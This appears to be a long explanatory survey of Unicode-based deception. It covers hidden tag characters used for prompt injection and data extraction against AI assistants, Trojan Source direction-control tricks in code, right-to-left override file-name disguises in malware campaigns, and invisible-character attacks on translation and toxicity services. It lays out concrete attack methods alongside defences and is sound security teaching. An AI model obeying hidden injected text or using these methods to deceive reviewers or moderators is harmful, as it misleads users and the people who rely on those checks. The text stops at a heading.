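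Google is right that removing tag characters would not stop prompt injection, since attackers could still write their instructions in visible text. But most phishing also deceives a person, and the calendar example does so through an assistant that the person trusts. Filtering out the characters also does little harm. AWS advises its customers to delete tag characters before the text reaches a model, or to block messages that contain them, and the main side effect is that a few flag emoji turn into plain black flags.

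Models can also write invisible characters, so some of the advice covers their output. Graves cites a 2024 demonstration in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger used tag characters with Microsoft Copilot to extract private data through a hidden link. *ASCII Smuggling for LLMs*, a guide from the testing-tool company Promptfoo, recommends filtering the characters from both prompts and responses. According to TNW, OpenAI took a broader approach in June 2026 by adding a "Lockdown Mode" to ChatGPT against prompt injection.

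A filter that removes only tag characters still lets other invisible characters through. Embrace The Red describes hiding text in variation selectors, and FireTail (2026) has tested assistants with text hidden that way inside emojis. FireTail recommends that companies record and inspect the raw bytes of every prompt, because ordinary logs show only the visible text. An investigator reading an ordinary log after an attack would see the same harmless message as the victim.

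## Direction and deletion controls, and source code that displays misleadingly

Unicode includes direction controls for languages such as Hebrew and Arabic. An attacker can use them to show a person letters or digits in one order while a program reads them in another. In 2021, two Cambridge researchers used them to write source code that a human reviewer would read differently from the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run.

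### How mixed text gets its display order

A line that mixes Arabic or Hebrew with English runs in both directions, and the Bidirectional Algorithm works out the display order from the direction of each character. Letters take the direction of their script. The digits of a number always read from left to right, but the number's place on the line depends on the letters around it. Spaces and most punctuation have no direction of their own and take one from their neighbours.

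The algorithm treats each paragraph separately. In outline, it has four steps:

1. Choose the paragraph's base direction, normally from its first letter.
2. Give each character an embedding level. UnicodeFYI, a reference site, describes this as a number from 0 to 125 that records direction and depth of nesting. Even levels run from left to right and odd levels from right to left.
3. On each line, reverse every stretch of text at the highest level, then every stretch at the next level or above, and so on down to level 1.
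4. Replace brackets and similar signs in right-to-left text with their mirror images.

In this example, capitals stand for Hebrew letters.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Stored order | I paid DAVID 250 today |
| Levels | 2 for the number, 1 for the name and the space after it, 0 for the rest |
| After reversing level 2 | I paid DAVID 052 today |
| After reversing levels 1 and 2 together | I paid 250 DIVAD today |

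The second reversal restores the order of the digits, and the name now reads correctly from right to left. The number has moved to the left of the name because it comes after the name in that reading direction.

Punctuation is harder to place. If a Hebrew company name ends in an exclamation mark and English text follows, the mark falls between a Hebrew letter and an English one. The algorithm gives it the paragraph's direction, which in an English paragraph puts it at the wrong end of the name. Writers need direction controls to correct such cases.

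### Embeddings, overrides and isolates

| Kind | Characters | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Marks | LRM (U+200E), RLM (U+200F), ALM (U+061C) | Act as an invisible letter with a direction |
| Embeddings | LRE (U+202A), RLE (U+202B) | Start a phrase with its own base direction |
| Overrides | LRO (U+202D), RLO (U+202E) | Force every following character into one direction |
| Isolates | LRI (U+2066), RLI (U+2067), FSI (U+2068) | Start a phrase with its own base direction and separate it from the surrounding text |

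PDF (U+202C) closes an embedding or override, and PDI (U+2069) closes an isolate. If the writer leaves any of these three open, its effect ends with the paragraph, according to the Unicode Consortium.

An English word reads backwards inside a right-to-left override, but still reads forwards inside a right-to-left embedding or isolate because its letters keep their own direction. The Unicode Consortium explains that characters in an embedding can change the order of characters outside it, and vice versa, whereas an isolate prevents both effects.

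Unicode 6.3 added isolates, following a 2012 proposal to the Unicode Consortium. They are useful when a program fills in a web page template with text whose direction isn't known in advance, such as a customer's name that could be English or Hebrew. The FSI control sets the direction of the name from its first letter and keeps the name from changing the order of the words around it.

### Reordering a number without changing how it looks

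Boucher gives the example of a payment instruction stored as "Send money to account", followed by a right-to-left override and the digits 4321. The override makes the digits display from right to left, like Hebrew letters, so the reader sees 1234. A translation model processes the digits in their stored order, and its French version ended in "compte 4321".

An English speaker could therefore approve a payment to one account while a French colleague sends it to another. The French text may show no sign of the trick, because models often turn the control character into an unknown token and discard it.

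An attacker has less freedom with real account numbers than in this example. Many contain check digits that detect most rearrangements, and the attacker must own the account that the rearranged number identifies. Neither restriction applies to prices and quantities, so an attacker can make a stored 91 display as 19.

For finer control, an attacker can swap two neighbouring pieces of text and leave the rest alone. The attacker stores the pieces in the wrong order, wraps each in a left-to-right isolate, and puts both inside a right-to-left override. The override displays the two isolates from right to left, which restores the original order on screen, while the text inside each isolate still runs left to right. Another layer of controls stops the override from affecting the rest of the sentence. Boucher's version uses ten control characters per swap, which add 30 bytes in UTF-8.

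A piece can itself contain a swap. By nesting swaps, Boucher's algorithm produces 2ⁿ⁻¹ stored orders that all display as the same string of n characters. One way to count them is to build the string up from its first character. The attacker can store each of the n − 1 remaining characters after everything so far or use a swap to store it before, giving two choices per character. For "abc", this gives four orders.

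| Where b goes | Where c goes | Stored order | Display |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a | After both | a b c | abc |
| Before a | After both | b a c | abc |
| After a | Before both | c a b | abc |
| Before a | Before both | c b a | abc |

A four-digit number has eight stored orders under this scheme, and a string of 20 characters has 524,288. Other ways of nesting reach the two remaining orders of "abc", so 2ⁿ⁻¹ is not an upper limit. Each swap inside another uses six of the 125 levels, so the display starts to ignore some of the controls after 20 layers.

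### Backspace, delete and carriage return

Deletion controls come from teletypes and punched tape. On a teletype, a kind of remote-controlled typewriter, a carriage return moved the printing position to the start of the line and a backspace moved it back one place. Delete was for punched tape, where an operator cancelled a character by punching every hole in its row. ASCII included carriage return and delete in 1963 and backspace in 1965.

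Some software still imitates the old machines. If a program prints "Hello", a carriage return and "Goodbye World" in a terminal, only "Goodbye World" remains visible, because the new text overwrites the old from the left. The second text must be at least as long as the first to hide it completely. "Hello World" followed by a carriage return and "Bye" leaves "Byelo World" on the screen. A web page treats the carriage return as a space and shows both texts.

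Deletions are the least practical of the four kinds of perturbation. In *Boosting Big Brother*, a study of search engines, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023) found that backspace and delete characters left visible traces in most browsers, and they expected attackers to avoid them. Deletions also rarely survive copying, so an attacker can't rely on a victim to paste one into a search box or translation service. The attacker has to send the stored characters directly to the target, for example in a file.

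### The Trojan Source attack

Direction controls have a more serious use in source code. Boucher and Ross Anderson named this method Trojan Source. It works because a compiler reads code in stored order, regardless of how it looks on screen.

Most programming languages reject stray control characters among their commands but accept almost anything inside comments, which are notes for human readers, and strings, which are pieces of text in quotation marks. The Bidirectional Algorithm has no rule for where a comment or string ends, so a control inside one can move text across its apparent boundary. The attacker has to find text that is a valid program in its stored order and also looks like one when displayed.

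| Pattern | What the reviewer sees | What the compiler reads |
|---|---|---|
| Early return | The word "return" inside a comment | A command that ends the current function |
| Commenting-out | A check, such as whether the user is an administrator | A comment that contains the check, which therefore never runs |
| Stretched string | A short string followed by a comment | One long string, so a comparison with the short one fails |

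Boucher's example of an early return is a Python function meant to withdraw money from a bank account. Its first line is a note enclosed in triple quotation marks.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Stored | `''' Subtract funds from bank account then ⟨RLI⟩''' ;return` |
| Displayed | `''' Subtract funds from bank account then return; '''` |

In the stored version, the note ends before "return", so Python runs that command and leaves the function before reaching the line that changes the balance. In the test program, Alice starts with 100 and pays out 50, but still has 100 afterwards.

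The control here is an isolate, so the pieces of text change places but the letters of "return" stay in order. Elsewhere in his thesis, Boucher mistakenly writes that the same isolate would display the letters abc as cba. Only an override reverses Latin letters.

The researchers first demonstrated the attack in C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go and Python, and later added SQL, Bash, Assembly and Solidity. Commenting-out worked in all twelve without any odd-looking code. Early returns looked natural in only four, partly because many languages end a comment with `*/`, which displays as `/*` when reversed. Solidity, a language for programs on the Ethereum blockchain, already rejected embeddings and overrides but accepted isolates, which were enough for the attack.

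An attacker still needs to get the code into a project. One way is to submit it to an open-source project, whose code anyone can inspect and propose changes to. Another is to post a useful-looking sample on a website where programmers look for answers, because direction controls normally survive copying and pasting.

Some reviewers would notice signs of the trick. Many editors colour comments differently from commands, so a word in the wrong colour can look suspicious. The cursor may also jump as it moves along an altered line. But these signs varied between editors, and an attacker who knows which editor a company uses can keep adjusting the code until it looks normal there.

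Homoglyphs can deceive reviewers too. Boucher and Anderson wrote programs with two functions that both appeared to be called "sayHello", though one name contained a Cyrillic Н. This worked in ten of the twelve languages. Invisible characters in function names mostly failed because nearly all the compilers they tested rejected them.

### The search for earlier attacks

Before publishing, Boucher and Anderson asked GitHub, the largest website for sharing source code, to check whether anyone was already using the method. GitHub searched more than a billion code changes from January to mid-October 2021 for unclosed direction controls in comments and strings. It found 7,444 changes, which led to 2,096 different files that were still public.

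Of these results, 98.8% were false alarms, such as badly formed text in right-to-left languages. Most of the rest were not attacks either. One was a security tool's example of why it checks for the override, and several were programs for disguising file extensions, an older use of the same control. Two came from organisations that had received the confidential warning and were testing the technique in public.

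An automatic warning based on this search may be tolerable despite its false-alarm rate of 98.8%. The search matched fewer than one change in 134,000, so most programmers would rarely see the warning.

### The 99-day disclosure

The researchers gave software makers time to prepare, sending the first warning on 25 July 2021 and publishing 99 days later, on 1 November. They contacted 13 companies and open-source projects themselves, and a coordination centre backed by the US government later brought the total to 19. Five companies paid rewards totalling $11,232.

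Several companies had hired outside firms to sort incoming reports. These firms looked for familiar types of flaw and closed many of the researchers' reports as harmless. Companies usually reopened a report when the researchers asked for a review by the company's own staff.

By the time Boucher submitted his thesis in December 2023, the responses were as follows.

| Software | Response |
|---|---|
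| Rust | Compiler warns by default; it already warned about homoglyphs |
| GCC, a compiler for C and C++ | Warns by default |
| Julia | Rejects unclosed direction controls in comments and strings |
| LLVM, the project behind the Clang compiler | Added checks to a separate tool, which programmers must choose to run |
| GitHub | Shows a warning banner and marks the affected line |
| Bitbucket | Shows the controls as code points |
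| GitLab | Shows the controls as a symbol and highlights suspected homoglyphs |
| Visual Studio Code | Shows the controls in red and puts a box around suspected homoglyphs |
| Emacs | Highlights suspicious controls |
| Visual Studio, Sublime Text | Ignore the controls, so the code appears in stored order |
| Java, Node.js | Declined, because they did not consider it a bug |
| Python | Might address it in a future version |
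| Go, C# | Made no commitment |

Oracle, which maintains Java, argued that the code deceives the reviewer, so review tools should catch it. The developers of Node.js, which runs JavaScript, objected that JavaScript has no separate compiling stage. An error would therefore appear only when someone ran the program, and a false alarm could stop software already in use.

Oracle is right that the deception happens in the editor, but a project's contributors may use a dozen different editors, while all of their code passes through the same compiler. A compiler warning protects them even if some of their editors display the code misleadingly, and the GitHub search suggests that few people would find it a nuisance. Node.js's objection is a better argument against blocking such code than against warning about it.

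### Why Unicode advises against a ban

Boucher and Anderson's simplest proposal was for programming languages to ban direction controls altogether. They preferred a milder rule that every control in a comment or string must have a matching control to close it.

The Unicode Consortium set up a group to work on the problem. In December 2022, *Seeking comments on a newly proposed Unicode TS* (Honermann, 2022) asked C++ programmers to review the group's first draft. The published version, *Unicode Source Code Handling* (Unicode Consortium, 2024), rejects a ban and gives examples that neither a ban nor the matching rule would fully cover.

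In one example, a line of Rust appears to shift a number's binary digits eight places to the right, which would divide it by 256, but it actually shifts them to the left, which multiplies it by 256. Right-to-left marks on either side of the operator `<<` make it display as `>>`. These marks don't need closing, so a check for unclosed controls would miss them.

In another example, Hebrew letters alone make the code display misleadingly, without any controls. A loop in the language Ada appears to run through the Hebrew alphabet from its first letter, alef, to its last, tav. The stored order is from tav to alef, which Ada treats as an empty range, so the loop never runs.

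A ban would also cause problems for honest programmers. If someone translates an error message and a variable name into Hebrew, an ordinary display may split the message in two and show the parts of the command in the wrong order. Direction controls are one way to fix this.

The Consortium recommends that editors lay out code according to its structure, so that text in a comment or string can't appear outside that comment or string. It also recommends that languages allow direction controls between the parts of a command, and that tools remove unnecessary controls and insert the correct ones. If a project runs such a tool on every contribution, its code will look right even in editors that don't lay out code by its structure.

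For a project written entirely in English, a ban is simpler and has almost no downside. The Consortium's approach is better for projects that include Hebrew or Arabic, but it depends on many separate makers of editors and programming languages to implement it.

Its guidance also covers characters that can make a program's lines look different from how the compiler reads them. Some editors start a new line at the line separator, U+2028, but C does not. If it comes at the end of a comment, the next command appears on its own line, but the compiler treats it as part of the comment and skips it. Homoglyphs can also mislead readers. One C program appears to set every cell of a table to zero but clears only a diagonal, because the inner loop counts with a Cyrillic і while the command inside it uses the outer loop's Latin i.

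### GlassWorm and invisible code in software packages

In October 2025, researchers at Koi Security found malicious add-ons for the editor Visual Studio Code in the Open VSX Registry, a public collection, and named the malware GlassWorm. Programmers had downloaded the add-ons more than 35,000 times, according to Endor Labs' *How GlassWorm Exploited Unicode Shadows in VS Code Supply Chains*.

Unlike Trojan Source, GlassWorm encoded its malicious code as a run of invisible characters, much like the hidden prompts for language models described earlier. These characters can't be executed directly, so a visible decoder has to convert them into ordinary program text and run the result. A careful reviewer could spot the decoder, but the string it decodes looks empty.

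MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2026), part of a widely used catalogue of attack methods, identifies the characters as private-use, meaning that Unicode leaves organisations to define them. It notes that programs typically show them as blanks if no font defines them, although some systems draw a box.

The malware spreads by stealing programmers' login details. According to MITRE's *GlassWorm* (2026), the attackers use the stolen accounts to add malicious code to the victims' projects. Other software includes those projects as components. The computer scientist Justin Cappos explains in NYU's *GlassWorm Malware Hides in Invisible Open-Source Code* that one infected component can carry malware far from where it started.

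A larger wave followed in March 2026. The Daily Perspective's *The Invisible Code Attack That Broke the Developer's Golden Rule* (2026) counts at least 151 compromised GitHub repositories, or project folders, between 3 and 9 March. It also reports that the attackers used AI to write convincing routine changes as cover. Scientific American's *Open-source software has an invisible vulnerability. Hackers have found it* reports hundreds of compromised components.

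GitHub, Bitbucket and GitLab began flagging direction controls after Trojan Source, but when Boucher wrote his thesis, none of them made other invisible characters visible.

MITRE added "Invisible Unicode" to its catalogue in April 2026 and considers the technique hard to prevent. That seems too pessimistic for hidden programs, which need a long run of invisible characters. Ordinary code seldom has more than a few together, mostly in emojis, so a code-sharing site could flag long runs with few false alarms.

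Such a check would stop only part of the campaign. According to MITRE, other GlassWorm variants use encrypted JavaScript or compiled Rust programs, which are also hard for a reviewer to read. The attackers could switch to those and keep spreading them through stolen accounts.

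## File names disguised with the right-to-left override

The right-to-left override can also disguise a file's type. People normally recognize the type by the extension, which is the end of the file name. Windows uses the extension to choose how to open the file, so a file ending in .pdf opens in a document reader and one ending in .exe runs as a program. An override placed before the end of the name makes that part display backwards, which can make a program look like a document.

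### How a program comes to look like a document

Suppose someone renames a harmless calculator program.

| Version | Name |
|---|---|
| Stored | `holiday_⟨RLO⟩fdp.exe` |
| Displayed | `holiday_exe.pdf` |

Windows finds .exe at the end of the stored name and starts the calculator, while the user sees a name that ends in .pdf.

The real extension remains visible, spelled backwards, just before the false one, so attackers try to make it blend in. MITRE ATT&CK's *Masquerading* (2020) gives the example of a JavaScript file that displays as photo_high_resj.png. The s of the reversed "js" completes "high res", so only the j looks out of place.

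Windows screensavers, which end in .scr, are another common choice. NCC-CSIRT (2026), the security response team of Nigeria's telecoms regulator, warns that they are programs that can run any code and that defenders often overlook them.

### From a browser flaw to mass email

Mozilla's *Download filename spoofing with RTL override* (2009) reports that the researchers Jesse Ruderman and Sid Stamm found that, for a file with such a name, Firefox's download window could show one name in its title bar and another in its body. Mozilla fixed the flaw in October 2009 and rated its impact "Low", but INCIBE's *CVE-2009-3376* (2009), the record kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The score probably reflects what an attacker could do once the program was running, whereas Mozilla may have given more weight to the fact that the user had to open the file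 first.

By 2011, criminals were using the trick in mass email. The email security company Commtouch, later renamed Cyren, had reported it the year before and now saw it again in messages about an "inter-company invoice". Each message had a zip file attached with a program inside that delivered the Bredolab malware. The program's name displayed as CORP_INVOICE_08.14.2011_Pr.phylexe.doc.

KrebsOnSecurity (2011) reported that other messages posed as UPS notices or credit card errors and carried password stealers such as SpyEye and ZeuS. Commtouch was seeing up to three outbreaks of malicious spam a day, compared with one every 10 to 14 days in 2010. These figures appear to cover malicious spam in general, so they don't measure how many messages used an override.

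KrebsOnSecurity gives the stored ending of the invoice's name as doc.exe, with the override before the d. That would display as exe.cod, so the stored ending must have been cod.exe.

### The Telegram case

In October 2017, researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky learned that attackers were sending disguised files through Telegram's Windows app. The attacks had begun in March 2017, according to the company's Securelist report *Zero-day vulnerability in Telegram*. The case became public in February 2018.

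The recipient saw what looked like a PNG image but was actually a script. Unless the user had turned it off, the standard Windows security warning appeared when they clicked on the file, and the script started only if they chose "Run". Some of the files then opened a real picture as a distraction while they installed cryptocurrency-mining software. Others let the attacker control the computer through a Telegram bot. On a server used in the attacks, the researchers found Telegram folders stolen from victims, containing encrypted documents, photos and recordings.

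Telegram fixed the flaw after Kaspersky reported it. All the cases Kaspersky found were in Russia, and it concluded that apparently only Russian criminals had known about the flaw. That conclusion is too strong, because the report covers only what the company's own products detected, and Kaspersky says the full scope is unknown. Several readers objected to the term "zero-day", meaning a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows of it. They argued that the trick was years old and affected Windows as well as Telegram.

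### The groups in MITRE's catalogue

MITRE's entry, last revised in May 2026, names five groups that have used direction overrides. All five are known mainly for espionage, so the trick is not limited to mass spam.

| Group | Recorded use |
|---|---|
| BlackTech | Names of malicious email attachments |
| BRONZE BUTLER | Several kinds of malware |
| Ferocious Kitten | Programs that appeared to have other extensions |
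| Ke3chang | Email attachments ending in .scr and .exe |
| Scarlet Mimic | Self-extracting RAR archives sent by email |

For Scarlet Mimic, the entry specifies the left-to-right override. This is probably a slip, since that character leaves English letters in their usual order.

Overrides can also mislead investigators. In the Windows Registry, where Windows keeps its settings, the graphical editor shows names containing an override in reverse, but the command-line tool does not by default. An earlier version of the MITRE ATT&CK entry advised defenders to check that their analysis tools print the true name.

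### Phishing attachments since 2023

Phishers have also used the override on files that are not programs. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) described an email that posed as a Microsoft 365 delivery report and asked the recipient to complete a tax form. The attachment's name appeared as lme.pdf, but the file was a saved email with the extension .eml. It opened as a fake Microsoft notice with a link that led through LinkedIn to a fake login page. The recipient became suspicious while trying to rename the file, because the right arrow key moved the cursor to the left.

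Gellin, in *Right to left override attacks are relics no more*, describes fake voicemail messages with an attachment that looked like a .wav sound file but was a web page with a form that collected passwords. His company, Hoxhunt, which sells anti-phishing training, dismissed the first example as a one-off but then saw more and more over several months. The post is marked as updated in January 2026 but gives no original publication date, so it is unclear when this increase happened.

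### The fake identity records of 2026

The most detailed recent case comes from Mexico. Rapid7's *From a Single Alert to 1,000 Files*, published in July 2026, began with a security alert about a user who had visited gobf.mx, an imitation of the government website where Mexicans look up their national identity records. The page asked for personal details and offered a record to download. Clicking the download button opened a Windows folder view of the attacker's server, containing a file that appeared as ReportFinal.rcs.pdf.

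The file was a screensaver program that installed PureRAT, which steals saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and Telegram sessions. The attacker probably stored the name as "ReportFinal." followed by the override and "fdp.scr". Windows hides the extensions of known file types by default, so it would hide .scr and display the name as ReportFinal.pdf instead of ReportFinal.rcs.pdf.

The attacker had left the server open, so Rapid7 could read its records for about five and a half days in June. They contained 2,441 "launch events", of which 2,384 were for this file. Computers at 1,869 internet addresses had accessed it, and almost 97% of all launch events came from Mexico. Rapid7 uses "launch event" to mean that a computer requested a program in a way that looked like an attempt to run it, which does not confirm that the malware ran. The number of addresses may also differ from the number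 of people, since several people can share an address and one person can use several.

The server held 1,048 files, including 236 for testing disguised names. Besides overrides, the attacker had tried double extensions and long runs of spaces before the real extension. Sixty shortcuts combined the override with look-alike letters in "pdf". Rapid7 concluded that the attacker had used language models to produce much of the code and test documentation.

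### How software treats these names

The published reports give only scattered information about how software responds.

| Software | Date | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 2011 | Refused to attach a disguised .exe, though part of its warning appeared backwards |
| macOS | 2011 | Displayed the false name |
| Telegram for Windows | By February 2018 | Fixed |
| Microsoft 365 | 2023 | Delivered the disguised .eml file |
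| Mimecast, an email filter | 2023 | Renamed the same file ___fdp.eml |
| Firefox for iOS | 2025 | Fixed in version 144.0 |

The 2023 results come from the person who received the email, not from a controlled test of the two services.

A mail filter may still block a disguised program, as Gmail did, because the override doesn't change the stored extension. A filter that already blocks .exe files needs no special rule. Attackers can avoid such filters by using .eml or .htm files, which businesses have more reason to accept. They can also put the program inside an archive. In 2011, many mail programs could not reliably scan zip files, and the Bredolab senders took advantage of this.

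Browsers have had to fix this kind of flaw more than once. Sixteen years after Mozilla's first advisory on the problem, GCVE's *Filename spoofing via Unicode Right-to-Left Override in Firefox for iOS* (2025) described a flaw that let websites disguise file names in the list of downloads. The record lists no known exploitation. In late 2025, the user umarzaidridwan11 reported a similar problem in Firefox for Android to Mozilla's bug tracker, but Mozilla had not confirmed it a month later.

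Companies can also watch for the character on their own computers. Elastic's rule *File with Right-to-Left Override Character (RTLO) Created/Executed* raises an alert when a Windows computer creates a file or starts a program whose name contains an override. MITRE ATT&CK's *Right-to-Left Override Masquerading Detection via Filename and Execution Context* (2025) also recommends considering the circumstances in which the file runs.

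Windows administrators can also block such programs. A KrebsOnSecurity reader described a policy that does this, but pointed out that it would not have stopped the 2023 attachment, because Windows opens an .eml file without running it as a program.

Gellin advises people to check the icon, because the operating system chooses it from the real file type. This check works for his web page disguised as a sound file. It is unreliable for .exe and .scr files, which can contain their own icons, and attackers often choose one that looks like a document.

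### What a ban would cost

Most Hebrew and Arabic file names don't need an override, but a name that mixes scripts can display in a confusing order. In this example, capitals stand for Hebrew letters.

| Version | Name |
|---|---|
| Stored | REPORT.pdf |
| Displayed in a left-to-right window | TROPER.pdf |
| Displayed in a right-to-left window | pdf.TROPER |

Direction controls are the remedy, as Sophos News (2018) pointed out when discussing the Telegram case. Splunk's *Detect RTLO In File Name*, another detection rule, lists regions with right-to-left languages as its known source of false alarms but gives no figures.

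Banning only the override would do much less harm than banning all direction controls, because writers could still use marks and isolates. It could still cause trouble with existing files, for instance when someone unpacks an old archive. It would also be incomplete, since other controls can reorder parts of a name, as they do in source code.

A better solution is to display the extension separately, so that nothing in the rest of the name can move or reverse it. Hebrew and Arabic names could then keep their controls. A KrebsOnSecurity reader said they had suggested something similar to Microsoft around 2010, and that Microsoft replied that Windows was working as intended.

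### Whether the trick is obsolete

The Mexican campaign shows that criminals still use the override, but many use simpler disguises. Microsoft (2026) described a phishing campaign against the hospitality industry in which the malicious files had names such as IMG-[number].png.lnk. Windows normally hides .lnk, the extension for shortcuts, so the name appears to end in .png without the override. *New malware campaign exploiting “Notepad++” identified*, a notice from Azerbaijan's cybersecurity response team, describes a script with a double extension that appeared to be a PDF called "Factory District.pdf". NVD's *CVE-2026-23863 Detail* records a flaw in WhatsApp for Windows that could have let attackers disguise programs using NUL, a control code with the value zero. WhatsApp's developers had seen no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

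None of these reports shows what share of malicious files use an override. Investigators write about cases they find interesting or their customers encounter, and they don't publish the total number of files they examined. MITRE lists five groups that have used overrides, but not how often they did so. Counts of registered software flaws are no better a guide. According to Cybersecurity Help's *#VU10469 Spoofing attack in Telegram Desktop for Windows* (2018), the Telegram flaw had no number in CVE, the standard public list, even though attackers were exploiting it.

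The success rate is also unknown. Rapid7's figures come closest to measuring it, but the victims in Mexico had asked for a document on a site they trusted, and many might have opened the file even without the override, under the name ReportFinal.scr. A company could isolate the override's effect by sending its staff a harmless test file under three names: one with the plain extension, one with a double extension and one with an override. Companies that run phishing exercises, such as Hoxhunt, could already do this.

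## The 2021 attacks on translation, toxicity and inference services

In 2021, two research groups showed that imperceptible perturbations could mislead the language services that large companies sell to other businesses. Luca Pajola and Mauro Conti at the University of Padua inserted invisible characters by a fixed rule. Boucher and colleagues tried all four kinds of perturbation and wrote a program to search for the most damaging ones. Both groups considered content moderation, among other uses. Moderators may depend on machine translation for languages they don't read and on automatic toxicity scores to find abusive comments, so someone who can mislead both systems can keep abuse online for longer.

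### The Zero-Width attack

In *Fall of Giants*, Pajola and Conti call their method the Zero-Width attack. They started with 1,430 hateful tweets and tried to make software treat them as harmless. They used VADER, a free sentiment program, to find the negative words, and ran their tests on the 1,094 tweets in which it found at least one. Their own program altered only those words, inserting characters chosen at random from a set of 24 zero-width characters. A light version put one in the middle of each negative word, and a heavy version put one between every two letters.

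The program never used the service it was attacking, so an attacker would need no practice queries and no knowledge of machine learning. But the attacker couldn't choose the result. In one test, the researchers put an invisible character between every two characters of "I wanna kill you", and Google Translate produced the Italian for "I love you", which they had not aimed for.

Before trying commercial services, the researchers trained their own classifiers on 1.6 million tweets labelled positive or negative. The table shows how often four neural networks mistook a negative tweet for a positive one.

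| Units the network reads | Treatment of unknown units | Unaltered | Light version | Heavy version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Unknown token | 6.3% | 37.3% | 36.6% |
| Words | Discarded | 6.9% | 37.8% | 37.2% |
| Characters | Unknown token | 7.6% | 12.5% | 21.3% |
| Characters | Discarded | 5.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |

One invisible character does as much harm as several to a network that reads words, because the first already turns "hate" into a word outside its vocabulary. A network that reads characters and discards unknown ones is left with the original letters, so its error rate should have stayed at 5.3%. The paper doesn't explain the small drop, but the program also split each tweet into words and rejoined them, which may have changed the spacing.

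Reading text as characters doesn't by itself protect a classifier. A simpler classifier in the same study used runs of up to five characters, and its error rate rose from 12.1% to 29.6% under the heavy version of the attack. Such a classifier doesn't recognize any run that contains an invisible character, so it has only single letters to work with.

### Results on twelve commercial services

Pajola and Conti then tested twelve services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The table gives the median result for eleven of them. The toxicity and negativity scores run from 0 to 1. For the other services, 1 means the altered tweet produced the same output as the original.

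| Service | What the number measures | Unaltered | Light version | Heavy version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective | Toxicity | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | Offensiveness | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Amazon Comprehend | Negativity | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Google Cloud Natural Language | Negativity | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| IBM Natural Language Understanding | Negativity | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
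| Microsoft Text Analytics | Negativity | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| IBM Tone Analyzer | Same emotions found | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Amazon Translate | Same Italian translation | 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| IBM Language Translator | Same Italian translation | 1 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Google Translation | Same Italian translation | 1 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Microsoft Translator | Same Italian translation | 1 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

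The twelfth, IBM's Personality Insights, produced one personality profile from the whole set of tweets. The heavy version pushed all five trait scores close to zero.

The study counts eleven services as vulnerable (all except Amazon Comprehend) and eight as strongly affected. The count of eight is more useful because the eleven include any service whose scores changed at all. A website that hid every comment scoring above 0.8 on Perspective would still have hidden a typical altered tweet. But a company using Microsoft Text Analytics to find hostile messages would have seen the median score fall from 0.95 to 0.05.

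Pajola and Conti suspected that the two toxicity services processed text as characters and handled unknown ones well, since their makers expected misspelled text from social media. They could not check this from outside. Microsoft's service also had spelling correction switched on, which may have repaired some of the words. They could not explain why Amazon's and IBM's translators withstood the light version of the attack when Google's and Microsoft's did not.

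### Bad Characters as an optimization problem

Boucher and colleagues used a program that looked for the most harmful places to put the invisible characters by trying many altered versions of a sentence and comparing the model's answers. A fixed rule may put the characters where they do little harm.

They write the model as a function f that turns a text x into an output f(x), and the alteration as a function p that turns x into p(x). The attacker has one of three goals:

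- any wrong output: f(p(x)) ≠ f(x)
- a particular output t: f(p(x)) = t
- a slower answer: time(f(p(x))) > time(f(x))

In each case, the alteration must stay within a perturbation budget b, so that dist(x, p(x)) ≤ b. Each unit of budget allows one invisible character, one homoglyph, one swap of neighbouring pieces of text, or one extra letter followed by a backspace. The main experiments used budgets from 0 to 5.

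The search also needs a score to rank wrong outputs by how well they serve the attacker's goal. For translation, the researchers used the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. The attacker maximises the distance from the normal translation if any wrong translation will do, or minimises the distance to a particular sentence if that is the target. For a classifier, the score can be the probability it assigns to each answer, and for a slowdown, the program measures the time taken.

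The search method, differential evolution, imitates natural selection:

1. The program creates 32 random candidates. Each is a list of numbers that says where the alterations go and which characters they use.
2. For each candidate, it builds a rival by taking another candidate's numbers and adding a scaled difference between two more. It may keep some of the original numbers as well.
3. It applies the rival's alterations to the sentence, sends the result to the model and keeps whichever of the two candidates scores better.
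4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for at most ten rounds, then returns the best candidate.

The pseudocode in the paper subtracts a candidate from itself in step 2, which would always give zero. This must be a misprint, because the method depends on differences between candidates.

The program needs only the model's outputs, so it works as a black-box attack. With 32 candidates and ten rounds, it calls the model about 352 times per sentence. Altering one sentence took 432 seconds on average for translation and 18 seconds for toxicity.

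Attackers may not need the search. When Boucher made examples by hand, the first or second random attempt usually worked, particularly against classifiers, which have few possible outputs.

### What each kind of perturbation does to the tokens

The four kinds of perturbation damage the model's input in different ways. The examples come from an English-to-French model, with its French output translated back into English here.

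| Kind | What the model receives | Original sentence | Meaning of the French output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | Unknown tokens between words, or a word cut into shorter pieces | The technology is there to do it. | The "chnology" of the environment is the "chnology" of the environment to the environment |
| Homoglyphs | An unknown token, or a rare token that the model has learned little about | I just can't believe where she was. | I believe I can't underestimate the place where the scribe was |
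| Reordering | Direction controls, with the letters in their stored order | A black box in your car? | A string of repeated letters |
| Deletions | Backspaces, with the extra letters still in place | This really is a must for our nation. | This "réalyya" is a must for the birth of love |

The clearest example of a word being split is in the sentence "And I think about my father." Inserting one invisible character after "think" and another after "fat" produced a French translation that expressed worry about "ma masse adipeuse" ("my fatty mass"), because the model treated "father" as "fat" and "her".

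The same sentence shows how quickly the damage grows. BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, scores a machine translation by the short word sequences it shares with a human one. On the scale used here, 100 is a perfect match.

| Invisible characters | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU score | 100 | 19.3 | 12.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

With five, the output was mostly the word "Et" ("And") repeated dozens of times.

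### Eight models and five tasks

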